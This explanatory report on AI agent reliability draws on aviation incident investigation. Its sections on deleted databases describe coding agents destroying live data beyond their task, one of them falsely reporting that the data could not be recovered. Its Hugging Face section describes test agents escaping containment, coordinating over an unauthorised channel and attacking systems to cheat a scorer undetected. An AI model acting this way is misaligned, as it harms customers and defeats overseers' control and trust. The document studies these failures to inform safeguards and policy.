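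| Test | Attacks that succeeded, older model | Attacks that succeeded, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| *Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5* | | |
| Gray Swan attacks, within 15 tries | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding, per try | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Operating a computer by its screen, per try | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Web browsing, per try | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| *GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra* | | |
| Gray Swan attacks, within 15 tries | 27.0% | 8.5% |
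| OpenAI's automated attacker, per try | 3.77% | 0.21% |

The improvements range from about threefold to about eighteenfold. The Claude figures are for models that reason before answering, without extra safeguards. The two Gray Swan rows come from different sets of attacks, so they can't be used to rank the companies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the set that Anthropic used and 27.0% on the set in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

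A model's attack success rate depends on which attacks are used. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was 0.5% in the 2026 competition and 2.5% when the organisers replayed a selection of attacks that had worked on at least one model. It was 4.7% against Gray Swan's strong attacks and 8.0% in Anthropic's browser tests with an automated attacker. None of these figures is a general failure rate for the model in the way that 0.18 fatal accidents per million flights is for airliners.

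Newer or more capable models do not always resist attacks much better. On Anthropic's set of attacks, the success rate was 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's browser test, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against its Mythos 5 model and only 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 when the models operated a computer through its screen. *INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark, gives rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Small models may do well partly because they are too weak to carry out what the attacker wants.

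Dziemian and colleagues looked for a link between the models' resistance and their scores on a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation of −0.31, which could easily have arisen by chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are. OpenAI attributes Astra's gains to training it against an automated attacker, so other developers can't expect the same improvement just by building a more capable model.

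The improvements may also be smaller against new attacks. Anthropic's coding test used an attacker that had practised on earlier models, which probably favours the latest one. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have easily got past defences that had been reported to stop every attack. Anthropic makes the same point about fixed sets of attacks. In July 2026 it was still setting up the programme that pays outsiders to attack Opus 5 directly.

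So the claim holds for the two companies' latest flagship models, tested on the same attacks as their predecessors. Other companies' models are harder to judge. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### A low rate with unlimited attempts

Companies can add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's strongest combination checks the text that reaches the agent and separately blocks dangerous actions. With both safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with ten tries each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on this result, but it also mentions that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

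If no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, by the rule of three. That limit applies only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, as they would if they arose by chance. An attacker who knows about the safeguards will look for something different.

An attacker motivated by money will keep trying as long as the average try earns more than it costs. Suppose each try costs one cent, a success is worth $500, and 0.2% of tries work. The average try then earns $1. If the developer cuts the success rate a hundredfold, to 0.002%, the average try earns one cent, which only covers its cost. Better resistance can therefore stop an attack even though the success rate never reaches zero. But if customers respond by letting the agent make payments a hundred times larger, a success is worth $50,000 and the average try earns $1 again.

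Attackers prefer the agents with access to the most money or data, whereas an airliner is no more likely to develop a fault because it is full. The frequency and severity of attacks therefore rise together, so multiplying their averages would understate the expected harm.

Defenders can limit the number of tries an attacker gets. Repeated attempts on one company's agent may attract attention, and David C advises companies to log an agent's actions and look into any that fail, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. But attackers can practise on a copy of the agent they have bought, where the victim can't see them. They may not need the same model either. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on other models, the attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each one.

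The NCSC's main advice is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the agent can then do. While an agent is handling a stranger's text, it should have no more power than the company would give that stranger. An email assistant built this way could summarise a message from an unknown sender, but it could not forward files or change a password in response. This rule is hard to apply to an agent that pays suppliers, because it has to read invoices from outside the company and move money in response. The company could require a person to confirm any new bank account. The agent could then still pay known suppliers on its own, but payments to new accounts, which are the most exposed to fraud, would be slower.

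## What limits the harm of a single failure

A plane or car crash harms only the people aboard and nearby. If the whole fleet shares the fault, the manufacturer can recall it or regulators can ground it, as they did with the 737 MAX after its second crash.

An agent has no seats to count. The harm it can do in one failure depends on what its permissions let it reach, how fast it acts, how much of the damage people can undo, and how many copies fail with it:

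harm = copies failing × damage each does before it reaches a limit or someone stops it − damage that people undo

Suppose an agent that pays suppliers starts sending $500 a second to the wrong account. If nobody notices for ten minutes, it sends $300,000. If its own account held only $20,000, the payments would stop after 40 seconds, whether or not anybody noticed. Fifty copies with $20,000 each could lose $1 million between them, less whatever the bank recovered.

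### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted the app's live database during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change anything (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. SaaStr writes in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* that it had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

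The agent ignored the warnings, and because Replit used one database for both experiments and live data, nothing else prevented it from deleting real records. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore them. According to The Stack (2025), Replit's quick-start guide already described a way to reverse database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have assumed the data was permanently lost.

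Replit responded by separating the test database from the live one. Its current documentation page, *Production databases*, states that the agent can't modify live data and can read only a copy of it. Some risk remains when a customer publishes an app, because Replit then copies the agent's structural changes from the test database to the live one. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer's approval, but a customer who doesn't confirm that a column was only renamed will lose its contents.

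The best-documented case of 2026 is that of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. In April, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Some of the rental firms could not operate without the software, so one deletion disrupted many businesses.

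Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found a token (a stored credential) on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens that cover a single project. Anyone who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

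Railway also keeps copies offsite in case of fire or hardware failure, and it recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway's first messages to Crane had suggested that it couldn't.

In both cases, the agent had permission to delete live data that it had no need to delete, and the company recovered because a usable copy survived. The same mistakes would have done almost no harm if the agent's permissions had been narrower. Without a surviving copy, they might have ruined a small business.

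Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Abdelwahab writes that this problem can't happen again, which is true of that request. However, an agent with the database password could still empty the tables without deleting the volume, so the delay would not protect them.

TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes a developer's unverified claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, about 470 a second. At that speed, a person watching the screen would barely have had time to understand what was happening, let alone stop it, so protection has to come from limits set beforehand or from a way to undo the damage.

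### When copies fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing severely on a given day. On average, the company can expect

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 failure a day

This average is the same whether the copies fail independently or all fail together, but the pattern of failures is completely different:

| Copies that fail on a given day | If they fail independently | If they fail together |
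|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| One | 36.8% | 0% |
| Two to nine | 26.4% | 0% |
| Ten or more | About 1 in 10 million | 0.1% (all 1,000) |

If the copies fail independently, the staff get used to dealing with a failure or two. If the copies fail together, the company usually has no failures, but about once every 1,000 days it has 1,000.

Correlated failure, in which many copies fail from the same cause, also makes a clean record misleading. If the company's 1,000 copies always fail together, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each day, the company has a 69% chance of getting through its first year without a failure. It would then have 365,000 failure-free days of agent work, and the rule of three would put the daily failure rate below about 1 in 120,000. That bound is far too low because the 1,000 copies amount to only one independent trial each day.

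Simultaneous failures can also do more harm than the same number spread out, because the people affected all need help at once. If a repair team can help ten customers a day and failures happen one at a time, each customer waits a day at most. If 1,000 failures happen at once, the last customer waits 100 days and the average customer waits about 50.

Even a small shared risk can therefore cause most of the waiting. If a tenth of each copy's risk comes from a cause that affects every copy, all 1,000 fail together only about once in 27 years. These joint failures account for a tenth of the expected failures but about 85% of the expected waiting.

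### Stopped taxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation around the same time that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

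In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counts at least 63 retrievals and writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure is for stops, and one car could have stopped several times.

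SFCTA also reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's published crash rates don't include this kind of harm, because a stopped car can delay an ambulance without crashing.

One car asking for help at a dark junction takes up very little of a remote assistant's time. But if 500 cars ask at once, and 20 assistants each need a minute per request, the last car waits 25 minutes. The real figures may be quite different, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car.

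Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests its cars make. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark intersections without asking. This should prevent another backlog, but a mistaken message would reach every car.

Similarly, more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the technology company Baidu stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. According to AP, the police blamed a "system malfunction". Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions and some passengers stranded on an expressway, but no injuries. Baidu had more than 1,000 taxis in the city, so perhaps a tenth of them stopped. If each taxi had had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping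 that evening, independently of the others, a hundred stoppages would have been practically impossible.

Both fleets stopped instead of crashing, which limited the harm. Agents have no safe state that applies as widely as stopping does for vehicles, and copies of an agent may have even more in common than the vehicles in a fleet.

### Do agents on one model fail together?

The experiments that Pan and colleagues cite suggest that agents built on one model tend to fail together, although the experiments don't show how many real customers would be harmed on the same day. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code and OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users show that one company's mistake can affect many users at once.

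Attacks can have the same effect. Using several models helps less than one might hope, because attacks that beat one model often work on others. Agents can also act together, as in July 2026, when nearly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Still, a fault in one model will rarely harm all its users equally. An agent without access to a database can't delete it, and a request that triggers a rare fault won't reach most agents on the same day. The true pattern is probably somewhere between the table's two columns, but working out where requires knowing which failures share a cause.

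Developers can reduce the number of copies that fail together. If a company sends an update to ten of its 1,000 agents first, a fault that appears right away will affect ten customers, but one that takes a month to appear will probably reach everybody. Pan and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, automatic controls that cut off a system when something goes wrong. A breaker might block all deletions if several agents deleted databases within the same minute.

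### Why the largest possible loss matters

Most failures are small, but when severity is heavy-tailed, a few large ones cause most of the harm. Judging an agent by its typical failure can then be very misleading.

Suppose a failure can cost anything from $1 to a cap of H dollars, and the probability density of a loss of x dollars is proportional to x^−1.5. A loss of about $100 is then roughly 32 times less likely than a loss of about $10. To find the average loss, multiply each loss by its density, integrate from 1 to H, and divide by the integral of the density alone:

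average = 2(√H − 1) / 2(1 − 1/√H) = √H

The table shows what happens as the cap rises.

| Largest possible loss | Median loss | Average loss | Share of all losses from the costliest 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.76 | $32 | 24% |
| $10,000 | $3.92 | $100 | 50% |
| $100,000 | $3.97 | $316 | 76% |
| $1,000,000 | $3.99 | $1,000 | 91% |

Raising the cap on a single failure's loss from $1,000 to $1 million barely changes the median loss but raises the average about 32-fold. An agent with the higher cap would have to fail about 32 times less often to keep the average loss per task the same. If it failed only ten times less often, its failures would cost its owner about three times as much per task.

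The company might not notice the change for a while. With a cap of $1 million, about 3% of failures cost more than $1,000, and these account for about 97% of the total loss. A sample of 30 failures has a 39% chance of including none of them.

These figures assume that no failure would cost more than the cap. Often, though, a spending limit stops a larger loss once it reaches the cap. The average is then 2√H − 1, which is nearly twice as high but grows at almost the same rate.

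The exponent matters much more. If the density were proportional to x^−2.5, the average loss would be just under $3 with either cap, and broader permissions would make little difference. Public records of agents' losses are too few to tell which pattern is closer to the truth. Deletions of whole databases suggest that large losses happen, but newspapers report them because they are dramatic, so we can't infer from them how many small failures went unreported.

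Airline deaths are heavy-tailed too, but the number of seats limits how many people on board can die in one crash. For an agent, the equivalent limit depends partly on its settings. A company that comes to trust its agent may give it a larger budget or access to more customers' records, which can make its failures more harmful even if it makes the same kinds of mistakes.

### How much damage can people undo?

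The best reason to expect software failures to do less harm is that people can often undo the damage. Nobody can reverse a plane crash, but Lemkin and Crane both got their data back. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some lecture notes. It deleted his syllabus and a year of notes, but he recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

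Recovery may work more often than reported cases suggest, because few people report a file they quickly restored. The argument is therefore largely right for accidental deletions, provided that a good copy exists.

The developer who reported losing 48,218 files had no copy elsewhere, and the agent also damaged the folder that held the project's version history. PocketOS had backups, but the agent's request deleted them along with the database. If a backup fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the agent, only one deletion in 100 would be permanent. But if the agent can delete the backup with the same credentials, every deletion might be permanent.

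Backups also fail for ordinary reasons. In October 2026, the producers of a Swedish television competition lost the finished edit of an entire season, and the broadcaster, TV4, blamed a failed backup system. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites press reports that an AI agent deleted the edit, but TV4 attributed the loss to "the human factor". The producers still had the raw footage but had to edit the season again.

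People can only undo damage that they notice in time. A missing database is obvious, but an agent's small changes to a few hundred prices may go unnoticed for weeks. If a shop keeps backups for seven days and finds the error on the tenth day, every backup contains it. Railway's 48-hour delay likewise helps only if someone notices the problem within 48 hours.

Other harm is permanent even if people notice it immediately. A company can't make a stranger forget a customer list that its agent emailed by mistake, and banks can't always recover a payment to a thief. Restoring a database doesn't give users back the time they spent without it, as PocketOS's customers found during their 30-hour outage. Attackers are likely to look for harm that victims can't reverse, since a thief gains nothing from a payment that the bank returns.

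Companies need to set their own limits if they want the bounded harm that Rabanser and colleagues expect of a reliable agent. An agent that restocks a shop could have a daily budget, and a nightly backup that the agent can't access would limit lost records to a day's work. The company could require approval before any action that can't be reversed, such as emailing customer data.

A $50 limit on each refund doesn't cap the total an agent can pay out, because it could refund thousands of customers. A daily limit of $2,000 for each copy of the agent is better, but 100 copies could still lose $200,000 a day. A shop that can afford to lose only $2,000 a day needs its payment system to enforce one daily limit across all the copies.

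## Accident investigation and incomplete incident records

Replit and Railway both changed their products after an AI agent deleted a customer's database, but each company decided what to investigate and how much to publish. After an airline crash, government investigators rather than the airline collect the evidence, work out the cause and publish their conclusions, so that other airlines and manufacturers can fix the same fault.

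### How aviation investigates accidents

Under US rules, an aviation accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between boarding and leaving the aircraft. The operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, and must also report some events that don't count as accidents, such as a fire in flight. The operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the investigators take over.

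Airliners carry two recorders to help investigators. One stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions. The other stores cockpit sound, but on most aircraft now flying it keeps only the last two hours. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, its laboratory completed 529 readouts of recorders and other devices that year. Evidence still gets lost. When a panel covering an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the cockpit recorder overwrote the sound of the accident before anyone saved it.

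Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for accident investigations worldwide. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can take part. Under the annex, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The reasoning is that people who fear punishment tell investigators less. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines and pilots can still be punished by other bodies, such as the FAA or the courts.

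The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify. It also asks the manufacturer, the airline and the unions for technical help, but its own board decides the cause. The president nominates the five board members and the Senate confirms them.

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and separated it in 1974, because the department's own rules and inspections might have contributed to an accident. In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers. It also found that poor FAA oversight had contributed, which an investigator employed by the FAA might have hesitated to write.

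The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its findings. It publishes recommendations, and reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed. It can issue urgent recommendations long before its final report. After an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, it issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route in less than six weeks and finished the investigation a year after the crash.

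### Reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly at that point in the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that pilots, controllers and mechanics could report mistakes and hazards in confidence. NASA runs it because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally won't punish someone who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days.

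NASA warns that the number of voluntary reports about a problem can't show how common it is, because people choose what to report. Aviation gets its accident rates from compulsory reports and uses voluntary ones to find hazards before they cause fatal accidents.

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a similar system for AI, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that sets standards but doesn't enforce rules. They estimated it would cost $10–25 million a year. Existing AI incident databases rely mainly on news stories, which Croxton and colleagues think cover only a small fraction of incidents.

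Near misses may be easier to collect from agents than from pilots. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a live database, software can log the attempt without anyone having to report it. A company could count such attempts every day and see which tools or instructions tend to cause them. But it has little reason to share the counts with competitors, who may soon make the same mistake.

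### Crash reports for driverless cars

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They report minor crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by having the software switch off just before impact.

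Companies don't always report incidents fully. Cruise's first reports on its October 2023 crash in San Francisco left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA could penalise the company because reporting was compulsory, and Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million.

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rates because Waymo publishes its mileage. If a competitor didn't, outsiders would have only a list of its crashes. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed wider reporting in his AV Safety Data Act, and his office quotes a supporter who calls the current data collection insufficient.

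### Who examined the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when its agents escaped the test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages over a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

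*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the sequence of events. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face published its own analysis on 29 July. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as a 91-page outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The reviewers were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report working at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts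 of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning.

OpenAI asked for the review and limited its scope. The review covers 26 June to 13 July, though Forlini gives the start date as 7 July. That period ended a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, so the reviewers did not examine why OpenAI took so long to realise this. The only public account of the delay is OpenAI's own report, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

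The review was still valuable because it corrected the explanation for the attack. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce answers that looked right, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat undetected. A developer who believed the early accounts might have protected the answers better without reducing the incentive to fool the scorer.

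METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to test whether that part caused the problem. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, compared with the six days OpenAI's reviewers had.

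Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argue that consent is the main weakness. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as saying that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident and OpenAI's conduct. They want Congress to create a body modelled on the NTSB.

### Bills and laws on AI incidents

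US politicians have proposed two boards of this kind. Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would set up an independent board of five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov reports that the board could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings, and would collect voluntary, anonymous reports of near misses.

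Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026. The bill would place a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board could not regulate, enforce rules or assign liability, and that a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation.

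Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to checks by outside organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An earlier draft proposed audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The outside checks would resemble a financial audit more than a crash investigation, because they would examine a company's precautions whether or not anything had gone wrong.

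Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act also has reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, but the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems until at least December 2027.

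| Body or law | Power to get evidence | Who investigates or checks | What it covers | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Subpoena | Independent agency | Every civil aviation accident in the US, and significant accidents in other transport | Causes and recommendations |
| Review of the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's consent | Three researchers at OpenAI's invitation | Agents' behaviour up to 13 July | 91-page report, with redactions |
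| Markey's bill | Subpoena | Independent board | Major cyber incidents, mainly in federal systems and critical infrastructure | Findings and recommendations |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Rules on access to information, but no announced subpoena power | Board inside CISA | Major cyber incidents that the board votes to examine | Criteria for choosing cases |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory outside checks | Licensed private organisations | Severe risks from the most capable models | Developers' safety information |
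| California | Fines for not reporting | State officials receive reports | Narrowly defined critical incidents | Anonymised yearly summary |
| EU AI Act | Demands for documents and access to models | The regulator itself | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | No duty to publish individual reports |

Markey's board comes closest to the NTSB. The ROOT CAUSE board would belong to CISA, which also advises on cybersecurity and might have reason to play down its own mistakes. Congress removed that conflict of interest from transport investigations in 1974. CISA would also have to find the staff. MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps* reports that, by the Democrats' count, the agency has lost nearly 1,000 employees since January 2025, about a third of its workforce.

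The United States has already tried a board inside the government for cybersecurity. President Biden ordered it in 2021, modelled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported. This Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, but its 2024 report concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies, which a department can't do to the NTSB's board.

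All of these proposals and laws cover far less than the NTSB does in aviation. Both boards would investigate only major cyber incidents, so neither would look into an agent that deleted a small company's database by mistake, as happened to PocketOS. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualifies.

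Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was a response to that intrusion but would probably not cover it. The bill would let the government order a dangerous system shut down and would require companies to report incidents within 15 days. But it excludes incidents during "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the intrusion began in a test. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

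None of the federal bills had become law by the end of November 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democratic control may help Markey's bill, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules and could veto it.

The future of the state laws is also uncertain. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own incident-reporting duties. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

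### What disclosed incidents can't show

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support the FRONTIER Act, point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on four things:

known incidents = exposure × frequency × share that someone detects × share of those that someone discloses

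If known incidents involving AI agents double in a year, agents may have become less reliable, people may have used them twice as much, or companies may have looked harder for incidents or become more willing to disclose them. Companies publish almost nothing about any of these four factors.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield write that nobody had detected these incidents when they happened. A chart of AI break-ins by date of announcement would show a jump in the summer of 2026, even though some of them had happened several months earlier.

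Incident records also can't give a failure rate if the number of tasks is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That would be one incident in about 23,000 tasks if the agents had done a million tasks, or one in about 23 million if they had done a billion. The 44 cases are useful for learning what agents do wrong, but not for estimating how often they do it. The rule of three doesn't help, because it also requires a task count.

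It is unclear whether to count the Hugging Face intrusion as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent that misbehaved. Those agents were 58% of the ones that used the unauthorised channel, but 58% is not a failure rate for OpenAI's agents because it leaves out the agents that never used the channel.

Selection also makes failures look more severe on average, because severe ones are more likely to become public. In the invented example below, an agent does the same amount of work in each of two years. Its developer halves every kind of failure in the second year, but a larger share of serious and severe failures becomes public because of a new law and more press attention.

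| Kind of failure | Year 1: failures | Year 1: publicly known | Year 2: failures | Year 2: publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Serious | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 20 |
| Severe | 100 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| All | 11,100 | 70 | 5,550 | 70 |

The agent failed half as often in the second year, and severe failures made up 0.9% of all failures in both years. But the public sees 70 failures in each year, and the severe share of those rises from 57% to 64%. Someone reading the news would conclude that the agent had not become more reliable and that its failures were getting worse. If companies instead hide their worst failures from regulators and customers, agents will look safer than they are.

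Airlines can hardly hide a fatal crash, but even severe agent failures can go unnoticed, as Anthropic's three break-ins did.

Companies could estimate how many failures they miss by comparing two independent ways of finding them, as biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 40 severe failures in a year, customers report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Monitoring therefore caught 12 of the 30 that customers reported, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all severe failures, the total is

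40 / 0.4 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different failures, so about 42 would be missing from both. This estimate is probably too low, because the same obvious failures are likely to appear on both lists. A company would also have to publish both lists and their overlap, which current reporting laws don't require.

### Arguments against copying the NTSB

There may be far too many agent failures to investigate them the way aviation accidents are investigated. If companies ran a billion agent tasks a day and one in a million ended in a severe failure, there would be 1,000 severe failures a day. The NTSB finished 1,436 reports in all of 2025. A board investigating agent failures would have to choose its cases, so its reports alone would not be enough to calculate a failure rate. The NTSB's findings, too, give an accident rate only when combined with airlines' reports of every accident and flight.

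Investigations may also be too slow. The NTSB took 17 months to finish investigating the Alaska Airlines panel, and at Anthropic's recent pace, it would release about nine new Opus models in that time. Findings about one model's training may be of little use by then. But some findings would stay useful longer because they concern the company. According to Forlini, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and a new model wouldn't fix that. A board could also issue early recommendations, as the NTSB did after the collision near Washington.

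Developers also worry about confidentiality. A detailed public account of an attack could help someone repeat it, and the evidence may include trade secrets or customers' data. Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for confidential information, investigations that begin only when clear criteria are met and cover only the incident, and a single agency with priority over others. Aviation investigators already handle sensitive evidence. US law, for example, restricts the release of cockpit recordings.

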